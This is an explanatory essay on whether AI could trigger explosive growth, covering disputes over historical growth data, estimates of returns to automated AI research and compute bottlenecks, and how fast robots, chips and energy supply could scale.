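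The evidence for acceleration is sensitive to errors in the population estimates. In Kremer's figures, the population grew from 170 million in AD 1 to 425 million in 1500, or about 0.06% a year, which is faster than in the 10,000 years before AD 1. If the true number in AD 1 was 255 million, growth was about 0.04% a year before that date and 0.03% after it, and the acceleration disappears. One widely used database puts the uncertainty for AD 1 at 75% in either direction.

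Roodman tested his result against errors in the old data. He raised all the figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, and then lowered them by the same factors, and the date for infinity moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this mostly tests what happens if historians were wrong in the same direction throughout, so it is a weak test of how much a mistake in a single year like AD 1 would matter.

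Garfinkel also has doubts about Kremer's model, which he thinks probably exaggerates how much new ideas contributed to growth before modern times. He also found that growth in the model may no longer accelerate if one of its main numbers is set using newer data. A simple calculation shows the same problem. In the general version of the model, population growth speeds up only if land's share of output, multiplied by the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is less than 1. One estimate from US data since 1930 puts that rate at 3.1. The product is then 1.03 if land's share is one-third, so growth doesn't accelerate, but 0.31 if the share is one-tenth, so it does. Kremer uses both shares in his paper, the larger one as a generous estimate.

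Garfinkel concludes that the Industrial Revolution could just as well have been a single jump. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose definition of takeoff appeared earlier, disagreed in a long reply. He accepted that the numbers from AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use, but he thought that dropping them removed just one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. He argued that growth clearly kept speeding up after 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with a few steady periods fits those centuries badly, even though it has more numbers to adjust and so ought to fit better.

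Christiano is right about the centuries after 1500, but that evidence doesn't settle the question, because a single transition lasting 400 years would look much the same. Roodman's results somewhat support Garfinkel's view, since the economy grew faster in the 19th century than Roodman's smooth curve predicts. Both points make it hard to trust any date based on extending the curve.

Even if growth has jumped only once, it could still rise above 2%. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky points out that if the Industrial Revolution was a new kind of growth, another kind could follow it. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* similarly suggests that growth might stay slower than the smooth curve implies for a while, and then jump. One or two earlier jumps are too few to predict when the next would come.

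### From people to machines

One could object that this history has no bearing on machines because it is about people, who need food and raise children. The objection seems right about the numbers. Roodman's exponent of 0.55 summarizes how farmers, plagues, cities and schools affected growth over 12,000 years, and there is no reason for an economy of AIs and robots to have the same one.

Only the mechanism behind past accelerations could carry over to AI, and AIs differ from people in ways that could make growth either faster or slower. A child takes many years to become a worker, while a copy of an AI can start work as soon as there is a chip to run it on. But a farming family could raise more farmers with little besides food, while making more AIs takes chip factories, power plants and mines. AIs would also have to find new ideas faster than the remaining ones get harder to find. Whether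 they could depends on the returns to research, which the population data don't measure.

The old loop also made very few people richer, because most of the extra output went to supporting a larger population. A loop of AIs and robots could likewise put most of its output into building more AIs and robots, so total output might grow explosively for some time before the average person's income did.

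## Can AI that improves AI keep getting faster?

AI research could run a much faster version of the old loop between people and ideas. When researchers find a better way to build or run AI systems, the same chips can run more copies of an AI, or a smarter one. If those AIs do the research, the next improvement comes sooner. Companies can improve software without waiting for factories to make more chips, so the loop might run for quite a while on the chips a company already has.

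A small part of this loop already exists. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found algorithms that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. That doesn't change much, but the loop becomes important if AI does nearly all of the research and each improvement speeds up the next one enough.

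In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good took the second condition for granted. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Toby Ord is less sure in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He writes that self-improvement could also just multiply the speed of progress by some amount, or produce gains that quickly fizzle out.

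### Research without researchers

AI research involves thinking up ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that most tests of AI's research ability cover software engineering and largely skip the choice of ideas. An AI could write nearly all of a company's code while the company still depended on its people for other parts of the research.

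Cotra's test of firing the whole technical staff avoids having to list the tasks. In the post where she restated it, she also described two milestones after adequacy. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow research more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", research would speed up if the people left. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a computer alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner. Cotra's threshold for full automation, a loss of less than 25%, lies somewhat beyond parity. She also applies all three milestones to AI production, meaning the chips, factories and power plants, which makes six in total.

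In April 2026 Cotra thought AI research was very close to adequacy. She expected that if every human researcher stopped work, the AIs would get badly stuck and progress would halt within weeks. But she would not have been totally shocked if tens of thousands of AIs writing terrible code could already move the field forward a little. This would be hard to test, because no company would hand over its research to AIs that could barely do it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, and thought parity could follow a couple of years later.

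By then the research workforce would be enormous. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated its size from the amount of text AI can produce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low end is far more than the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

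The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than today's models. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote Forethought's report on the software loop, think the first such AIs might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the compute required to fall quickly after that.

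### The returns parameter

A large workforce speeds up research, but the research won't necessarily keep accelerating. Davidson and Eth illustrate this with a single AI that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The two AIs need three months for their six papers, and the resulting four AIs need 4.5 months for their 18. Progress slows down because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the workforce only doubles.

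If each doubling took only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second would take 1.5 months and the third about 1.1, and progress would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both examples, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, whether by running twice as many AIs or by running better ones.

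To see what r implies, let S be the level of the software and W all the research work done so far. The definition means that:

S is proportional to W^r, so W is proportional to S^(1/r)

To double S, researchers have to raise W to 2^(1/r) times its old value. The next doubling starts from this larger total and raises it by the same factor, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last one. If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, the workforce has meanwhile doubled. Dividing the work by the workforce gives the time:

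time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The arithmetic is the same as in the loop between people and ideas, with e equal to 1 − 1/r. The table shows how long a series of doublings takes if the first one takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 44 months | 148 months | 983 months |
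| 1 | equally long | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 24 months | 38 months | 50 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 17 months | 20 months | 20 months |

Small differences in r greatly change how long improvement takes. A million-fold improvement takes 82 years if r is 0.8 and about four years if r is 1.2. If r is 2, the second ten doublings take less than three weeks in total.

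Davidson and Eth estimated in early 2025 that AI software took roughly six months to double with human researchers. Millions of automated researchers would probably make the first doubling faster. If it took one month, every time in the table would be one-sixth as long, and software could improve 1,000-fold in about two years even with r at 0.8. So a loop that eventually slows down could still produce a lot of progress first.

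### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The usual source for the first main objection is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed far more researchers over time to keep progressing at the same rate. If AI research works the same way, each improvement will be harder to find than the last.

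It almost certainly will be, but r can still be above 1. For the US economy as a whole, the estimate of 3.1 in the previous section corresponds to an r of about 0.32, so each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. For computer hardware, Davidson estimated that r has historically been about 7, and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. These numbers are probably somewhat too high, because some of the gains attributed to research spending came from experience and larger factories. The spending also includes money for equipment as well as researchers. Still, r for hardware seems to be well above 1, even though Bloom and his colleagues found that ideas in the field were getting harder to find.

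For AI software, Davidson and Eth relied mainly on the research group Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this rate with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject and got a median r of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

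Davidson and Eth then raised the estimate of r because it leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training, which might double r, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency, which might double it again. Their best guess became 1 to 4. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgments, and they do more than the measurements to lift the range above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) made newer estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90% range (1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1. The other two ranges include values well below 1.

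Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, however, that counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. For example, language models use ideas from computer vision, but a count of language papers misses the work behind those ideas. The true r is higher than their estimate if the missing work grew more slowly than the work they counted, and lower if it grew faster. The estimates also measure how cheaply companies can train an AI, while the size of an automated workforce depends on how cheaply they can run one, and nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

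Even the speed of software progress is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several estimates. An older estimate of threefold a year covers only the first stage of training, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) puts the improvement across all stages at about tenfold a year. Researchers and computing power have both grown about threefold a year. If r is the growth of software divided by the growth of these inputs, the slower estimate gives an r of 1 and the faster one gives 2.1.

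### Experiments need chips

The other main objection seems harder to answer. All these estimates come from years in which AI companies were rapidly adding computing power (compute). Epoch AI estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its models. Some progress that looks like the work of clever researchers may have come from running more experiments. If AI labor grows a million-fold while the number of chips stays the same, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

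Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether labor can replace compute in AI research. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative prices change. If σ is above 1, labor can replace compute, and a software explosion only requires r to be above 1. If σ is below 1, compute caps research effort, however many AIs do the research. An explosion would then be possible only if each improvement made later ones so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could have started the explosion alone. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

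Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, one per company per year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in this period. In their baseline version, each 1% fall in its relative price went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labor and compute can easily replace each other.

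The second version counts experiments instead of compute. Results from a small model may be a poor guide to the largest ones, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the company's best model. These experiments became more expensive as the best models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

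The same data therefore suggest either that a software explosion is possible or that it is practically ruled out, depending on what counts as an input. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The baseline uses better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed the result completely.

Neither number is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years. Based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute at every company. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run, the input the second version focuses on, never changed. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training, instead of one-third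 as much. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the results, but it is hard to be confident that the ratio stayed constant for ten years.

Ho and Whitfill considered a case in between, where σ is exactly 1. Compute never sets a hard limit on progress, but adding labor alone helps less than adding both labor and compute. The gap grows with compute's importance to research, and they estimate compute's share at about two-thirds. Only the remaining third of r then contributes to the feedback loop. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to between 0.4 and 0.63, so each doubling takes about 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as the last. Even the r of 2.1 implied by tenfold software progress would fall to 0.7.

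### Can better software replace experiments?

Davidson and Eth reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a researcher could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Doubling the efficiency of software would then double both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, so Ho and Whitfill's reason for dividing r by three would no longer apply.

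This works only if small experiments stay useful. Davidson and Eth concede that if the best model is someday the equivalent of a GPT-12, researchers may not learn much from experiments with a GPT-3. The same problem appears in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where better algorithms improve the experiments and the best models equally, so a company can still run only the same number of experiments at the scale of its best model. The disagreement about compute therefore depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. Chan, Winter and colleagues say the evidence can't settle this yet.

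Some evidence suggests that researchers can learn about large models from much smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But making experiments a thousand times smaller multiplies the number researchers can run by 1,000 only once, and then the number stops growing again. To keep the loop going, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

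Other evidence suggests that r would be lower than the historical estimates if the number of chips were fixed. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, greatly improves large models but helps small ones much less. Some past algorithms may have worked only because companies kept building larger computers to run them on, and researchers would lose this source of progress without more chips.

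Davidson and Eth also expect abundant AI labor to make each experiment more valuable. AIs could check the code for bugs before running it, choose experiments more carefully, and stop them as soon as the result is clear. They could also improve prompts and the software around a model, which takes relatively little compute. This seems likely to help, but nobody has measured how much.

A ceiling could also be fairly high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson examined a formula that economists might use for this objection, with a σ of about 0.83. In that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. This would not be an explosion in the strict sense, because progress would stop accelerating, but a year's worth of software progress would take about 12 days.

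Davidson and Eth lowered their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to account for fixed hardware. They were reluctant to give a number for the chance of a software explosion, but put it at 30 to 60% if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene. AI researchers are just as divided, according to the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

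Companies would keep adding chips once AI could do their research, so an explosion driven by both hardware and software is more likely than one driven by software alone. Better evidence about the software loop could come from inside the companies. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much less those with small budgets achieve. A cheaper option, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

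### Partly automated research

Progress could start to accelerate before AI does all the research. To work out how strong the loop would have to be, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the effect of research on software, the effect of better software on AI's abilities, and the effect of more able AI on research. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the company adds no people or chips.

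They set the first effect at 1 and the second at 6.5. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The third effect then has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research at least about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made the company's research four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration. The factor of four comes from estimates by Anthropic's staff, which a later section examines. Cunningham and colleagues think that factor is very likely too high.

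But 9% is an average, and they think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the effect would have been 19% per point, and the loop would already have been strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that this was happening throughout 2025 and early 2026, but it can't show how close the newest models are to that point.

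Cheaper AI might not be enough at this stage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. Running more copies of an AI speeds up only the tasks it can already handle, while a more capable AI also leaves fewer tasks for people. So knowing r, which describes research after full automation, doesn't help much in predicting how quickly AI will take over the last human tasks.

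### How fast and how large?

Chan, Winter and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if r stayed near Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and nothing else slowed it. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

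This is probably too fast even on its own assumptions. The average r behind it is about 1.39, so by the formula above, each doubling should take 82% as long as the last. The lower figure of 76% comes from an estimate that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Since researchers duplicate some work, doubling their number should less than double the speed of progress. If it exactly doubled the speed, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for duplication, it would take about 30 months.

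Training also takes time. A training run for a leading model can last three months or more, and even millions of researchers would have to wait for it to finish before they could build on the model. Davidson and Eth suggest using some of the gains in efficiency to shorten the runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the previous one, the total stays under 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 20 months, however many runs there are. If each takes 75% as long, the total stays under eight months. Shortening the runs uses up gains that could have gone into better models, so progress would accelerate less. Davidson estimated that the need for training would make the path from full automation to superhuman AI up to about three times as long.

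The size of an explosion depends on how much room for improvement is left. Davidson and Eth estimate very roughly that a human brain performs 10²⁴ calculations between birth and age 30. In early 2025, companies were using nearly 10²⁶ to train a single model. If software could learn as efficiently as a brain, the same chips could do about 100 times as much, which is between six and seven doublings. There may be room for more, since nobody has shown that the brain is close to the limit of efficiency.

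In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. They estimated the limits by asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the brain. Davidson later agreed with critics that the range should have been much wider, with more weight on very large explosions.

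These odds make Cotra's expectation of ten or more years of AI progress in a year or two look bold but not extreme. Davidson and Houlden considered ten years of progress in one year unlikely, but they counted only software progress. Cotra also expects AI to build more chips.

A fast loop could also produce AI that is superhuman at improving algorithms but much less capable at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. AI research suits AI because a program can quickly test whether a change worked, and AI can learn from the result. In biology, AI may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Cotra's claim about 2050 requires broader ability, because an AI that was brilliant only at AI research could not run a chip factory or design a better robot.

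## How would faster research reach factories, robots and materials?

An AI that only improved itself inside a data center would change little else in the world. For 2050 to look as strange as Cotra expects, machines would also have to dig, build, carry and repair things on an enormous scale. They could do this by making far more of what people already know how to make, which takes robots, power and raw materials but little new science. They could also invent new kinds of machines, which would require experiments.

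### Better chips and more chips

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe two feedback loops besides the software loop. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs chips that do more calculations for the same cost. In the chip-production loop, AIs and robots build more chip factories, along with the power plants and equipment that the factories and chips need. The gains from all three loops multiply:

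AI workforce = software efficiency × performance per chip × number of chips

If each of these doubles, the workforce grows eightfold. According to Davidson and colleagues, a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company. One that uses the whole chain would spread power more widely, because making chips involves many countries and industries.

Research on chips has had high returns in the past, and Davidson estimated the returns parameter for AI chips at about 5. By the formula in the previous section, each doubling of performance would take only 57% as long as the last if AIs did all the research. But the formula assumes that the workforce doubles as soon as the technology does. A better chip design adds nothing to the workforce until a factory has made the chips, which takes months, so factories soon limit the pace of progress.

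The chip-production loop doesn't need new ideas. Good ideas get harder to find, but the tenth copy of a factory is no harder to design than the second. This is probably one reason Davidson and MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, consider the case for self-sustaining growth stronger for physical industry than for software. But factories take a long time to build, and today people have to help at almost every step.

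### An AI economy without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) described a chip-production loop that no longer needs people and went through what an economy with such a loop would have to do.

To keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on, including the power plants, buildings and chips. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but after that they would need more hardware. In her Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra imagines robots mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building data centers and power stations. Over longer periods, the AIs would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic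 storms.

An AI that could run a power plant wouldn't count toward this milestone if people still ran all the power plants. But Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the AIs are capable enough. The industry faces few consumer regulations, its culture favors new technology, and AI companies can take over the work of suppliers who are slow to automate.

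In her later post on six milestones, also in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains why she expects the physical work to follow quickly from automated research. The resulting AIs could probably learn new skills, including controlling robots, mining, electrical engineering and making chips, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. The main remaining work would be to install the AIs in enough places and build enough machines for them to operate.

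When Cotra and Lee debated the idea, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes. Lee thinks it will stay high for a long time because so much of the work is scattered. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there needs help. A robot might do 99% of such a job and still need a person there for the rest.

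Lee also pointed out that much of what chip workers know isn't written down. If they all disappeared tomorrow, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it could take everyone else decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would train AIs on this knowledge beforehand because it is so profitable, and that very capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. In Lee's example every expert disappears at once, but in Cotra's ten-year forecast AIs would learn alongside the experts for years. His point is stronger if AIs go from first reaching the factories to running them within a year.

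### How fast could robots build robots?

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the growth of an automated economy into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots do all the physical work, and finally nanotechnology takes over. Davidson and Hadshar think the amount of physical labor could eventually double in days.

Growth in the first stage can start without robots. An AI could use a camera and an earpiece to talk an untrained person through installing an electrical transformer. Lee accepts that a whole society could work this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, although he hopes people would refuse. But the supply of people is limited, so this kind of growth eventually stops.

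Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that used to employ Cotra, estimated how fast the economy could grow once robots replace the workers (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminum smelter, for example, needs a certain amount of ore, electricity and machinery for each ton of metal. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. From these tables, Binder calculated the fastest rate at which the industries could together expand by producing everything they need, including robots and chips.

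Suppose an industry has factories and robots worth $100 million. They make new machinery at a rate of $70 million a year, after subtracting the cost of materials and of replacing whatever has worn out. If the industry puts each new machine to work immediately, it doubles in size in about 12 months.

Real economies grow much more slowly because they consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace old equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them. With robots as workers, the economy could reinvest nearly everything. Binder finds that it could then double its physical output roughly every year without new technology, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

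Output that doubles every year grows 2¹⁰-fold, or about 1,000-fold, in ten years. The table shows how much difference the doubling time makes.

| Doubling time | Growth in 5 years | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | 33,000-fold |
| 20 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| 2 years | 6-fold | 32-fold | 181-fold |

Cotra's dates leave about 15 years for this growth. If output doubled every year, it would grow about 33,000-fold in that time, roughly half the 60,000-fold rise since 10,000 BC.

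But Binder expects doubling to take longer than a year at first. If AI that could do all human work arrived today, there would be few robots and not enough machine tools to make more. Investors would compete for machinery and builders, so physical goods would become more expensive for a while, and more people might work in factories. In his model of this transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If all output followed that path and then doubled every year, it would grow about 2,000-fold in 15 years, compared with 33,000-fold if it doubled every year from the start.

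That is still far more than the 30-fold rise in income per person since 10,000 BC. For people to receive 30 times as many goods as now while half of all output goes into new machines, output has to grow about 48-fold. This takes about 12 years with Binder's slow start and a doubling every 20 months after that. If AI could do all human work in 2032, output would reach that level around 2044, six years before Cotra's date.

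Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks can do that one. By the same arithmetic, if robots did all but Lee's last 1% of the work, production could grow 100-fold. The AIs would not be self-sufficient, but the world could already have changed as much as Cotra expects. But workers would have to move to the right places and learn the right skills, which Binder's arithmetic doesn't account for.

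The estimates for nanotechnology are supported by much less evidence. Living things prove that some small machines can copy themselves very quickly, and Cotra imagines AIs eventually running inside microscopic machines that replicate within hours, as bacteria do. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doubling. But Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) treats comparisons with living things as weak evidence. Fruit fly populations can double in days, but nobody knows whether that is a good guide to what an AI could build.

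The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum objected more broadly that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show what a robot economy would have to buy, assuming that robots can do the work.

### What robots could do in 2026

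According to Binder, by August 2026 robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. They learned to do this from recordings of people operating machines by remote control. Language models could also run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs.

Newer systems also handled unfamiliar tasks better. The venture capital firm a16z reports that NVIDIA's DreamZero can attempt tasks and work in surroundings that were not in its training data. The company Generalist trained another system, GEN-1, on more than half a million hours of physical activity, mostly recorded by cheap devices that people wore while doing everyday tasks. As an investor, a16z has reasons to be enthusiastic about such systems, and working in a new room is much easier than working for a year without a fault.

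Most humanoid robots weren't doing much useful work. Denain and Rivière (2026) found in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. The table shows the paper's estimates of how many robots the world makes.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
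| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If production of humanoids kept doubling at that rate, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this very speculative, because doubling from a few hundred robots is much easier than doubling from a few hundred thousand.

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots aren't more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are a large part of the problem. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. In their debate, the interviewer Clara Collier summarized an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots may not even have the sensors to collect the training data they would need to do the same.

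Binder's history of remote control supports Cotra, who thinks the main problem with robots is their brains. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery through machines. Amputees have farmed and welded with a prosthetic hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work with such crude hands, better control should make existing machines much more useful. Lee partly agrees, and says cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment to suit them, for instance by giving it bigger knobs.

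But remote manipulators paid off only where a person could not be present, so they don't show that robots would be cheap enough for ordinary work. Binder thinks they would be. He calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes that it saves the full wage for all 168 hours of the week, about what four people with 40-hour jobs would earn. If it replaced only one of them, it would pay for itself in about 25 weeks, which would still make it an excellent investment.

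Reliability may be a bigger problem than price. Lee's example is a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Binder finds that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without greatly slowing the growth of an automated economy. A robot that lasts one-tenth as long costs about ten times as much per hour of work, so fairly fragile robots shouldn't greatly slow growth either. Whether Lee's robot would depends on how much the weekly repair costs.

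Lee expects these problems to take a long time because similar ones did before. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The technology worked and the company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of situations about ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take. Brooks says more generally that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than making it work at first.

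These are good reasons to distrust impressive demonstrations. They are weaker evidence about what happens after AI can outperform the best human engineers, because Starship and Waymo relied on human engineers. How much such AI would shorten the delays depends on whether they came from hard thinking or from things like building factories and running long tests.

### How long would it take to make enough robots?

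Denain and Rivière studied how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. For comparison, they looked at earlier emergencies. US fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. The United States also built a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, but this took four years even with huge government spending.

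The first delay is building new factories. In China, a robot factory would take about six to nine months to build with unlimited money. Most Western countries would need at least two years, though companies could convert a car factory in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. A few big companies could probably manage a project that large.

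The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with more dexterous hands might need three times as many. But reducers don't require clean rooms as chips do, and Denain and Rivière think suppliers could increase production 10 to 30 times under strong demand.

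If useful robots arrived at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If they worked around the clock, 5 to 10 million robots could replace 20 to 40 million full-time workers. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on about that many people.

By this estimate, it would take three or four years to make enough robots, while Cotra guessed one year or maybe a couple. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion and that robots don't help to build robots. In Cotra's scenario, superhuman AIs run it, and they arrive in the early 2030s, when the robot industry should be larger. With those advantages, two years might be possible, but one seems too short because building the factories alone would take most of that time.

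Her claim about 2050 would still hold if progress were delayed by a few years. If output doubles every year, a three-year delay leaves it at one-eighth of what it would have been, and one-eighth of a 2,000-fold rise is still 250-fold. But the claim fails if robots good enough to run the AI supply chain take close to Lee's median of 50 years to arrive.

### Energy and raw materials

Data centers already show how hard it is to expand quickly, even with plenty of money. The International Energy Agency (IEA) warned in November 2026 that their energy use could double by 2030 and strain power grids (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Chips are a bottleneck too. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said AI companies were already straining the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which wasn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected within a year or two.

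The IEA expects world electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. Binder's automated economy would double it in four years and again in the next two. The IEA wasn't forecasting an economy run by robots, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but robots would have to expand the power supply much faster than the agency expects. Building more factories could end a chip shortage, but power grids also need land and permits, so robots alone would not be enough to expand them.

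Energy also sets a more basic limit on growth. A power source has to produce as much energy as it took to build before it has supplied enough to build a copy of itself. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* uses the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day, so it needs ten days to produce the energy for another panel. If all the energy from such panels went into making new ones, their number could grow by at most 10% a day, doubling in about a week. An economy that ran on them could not keep growing faster than that, even if nothing else limited it.

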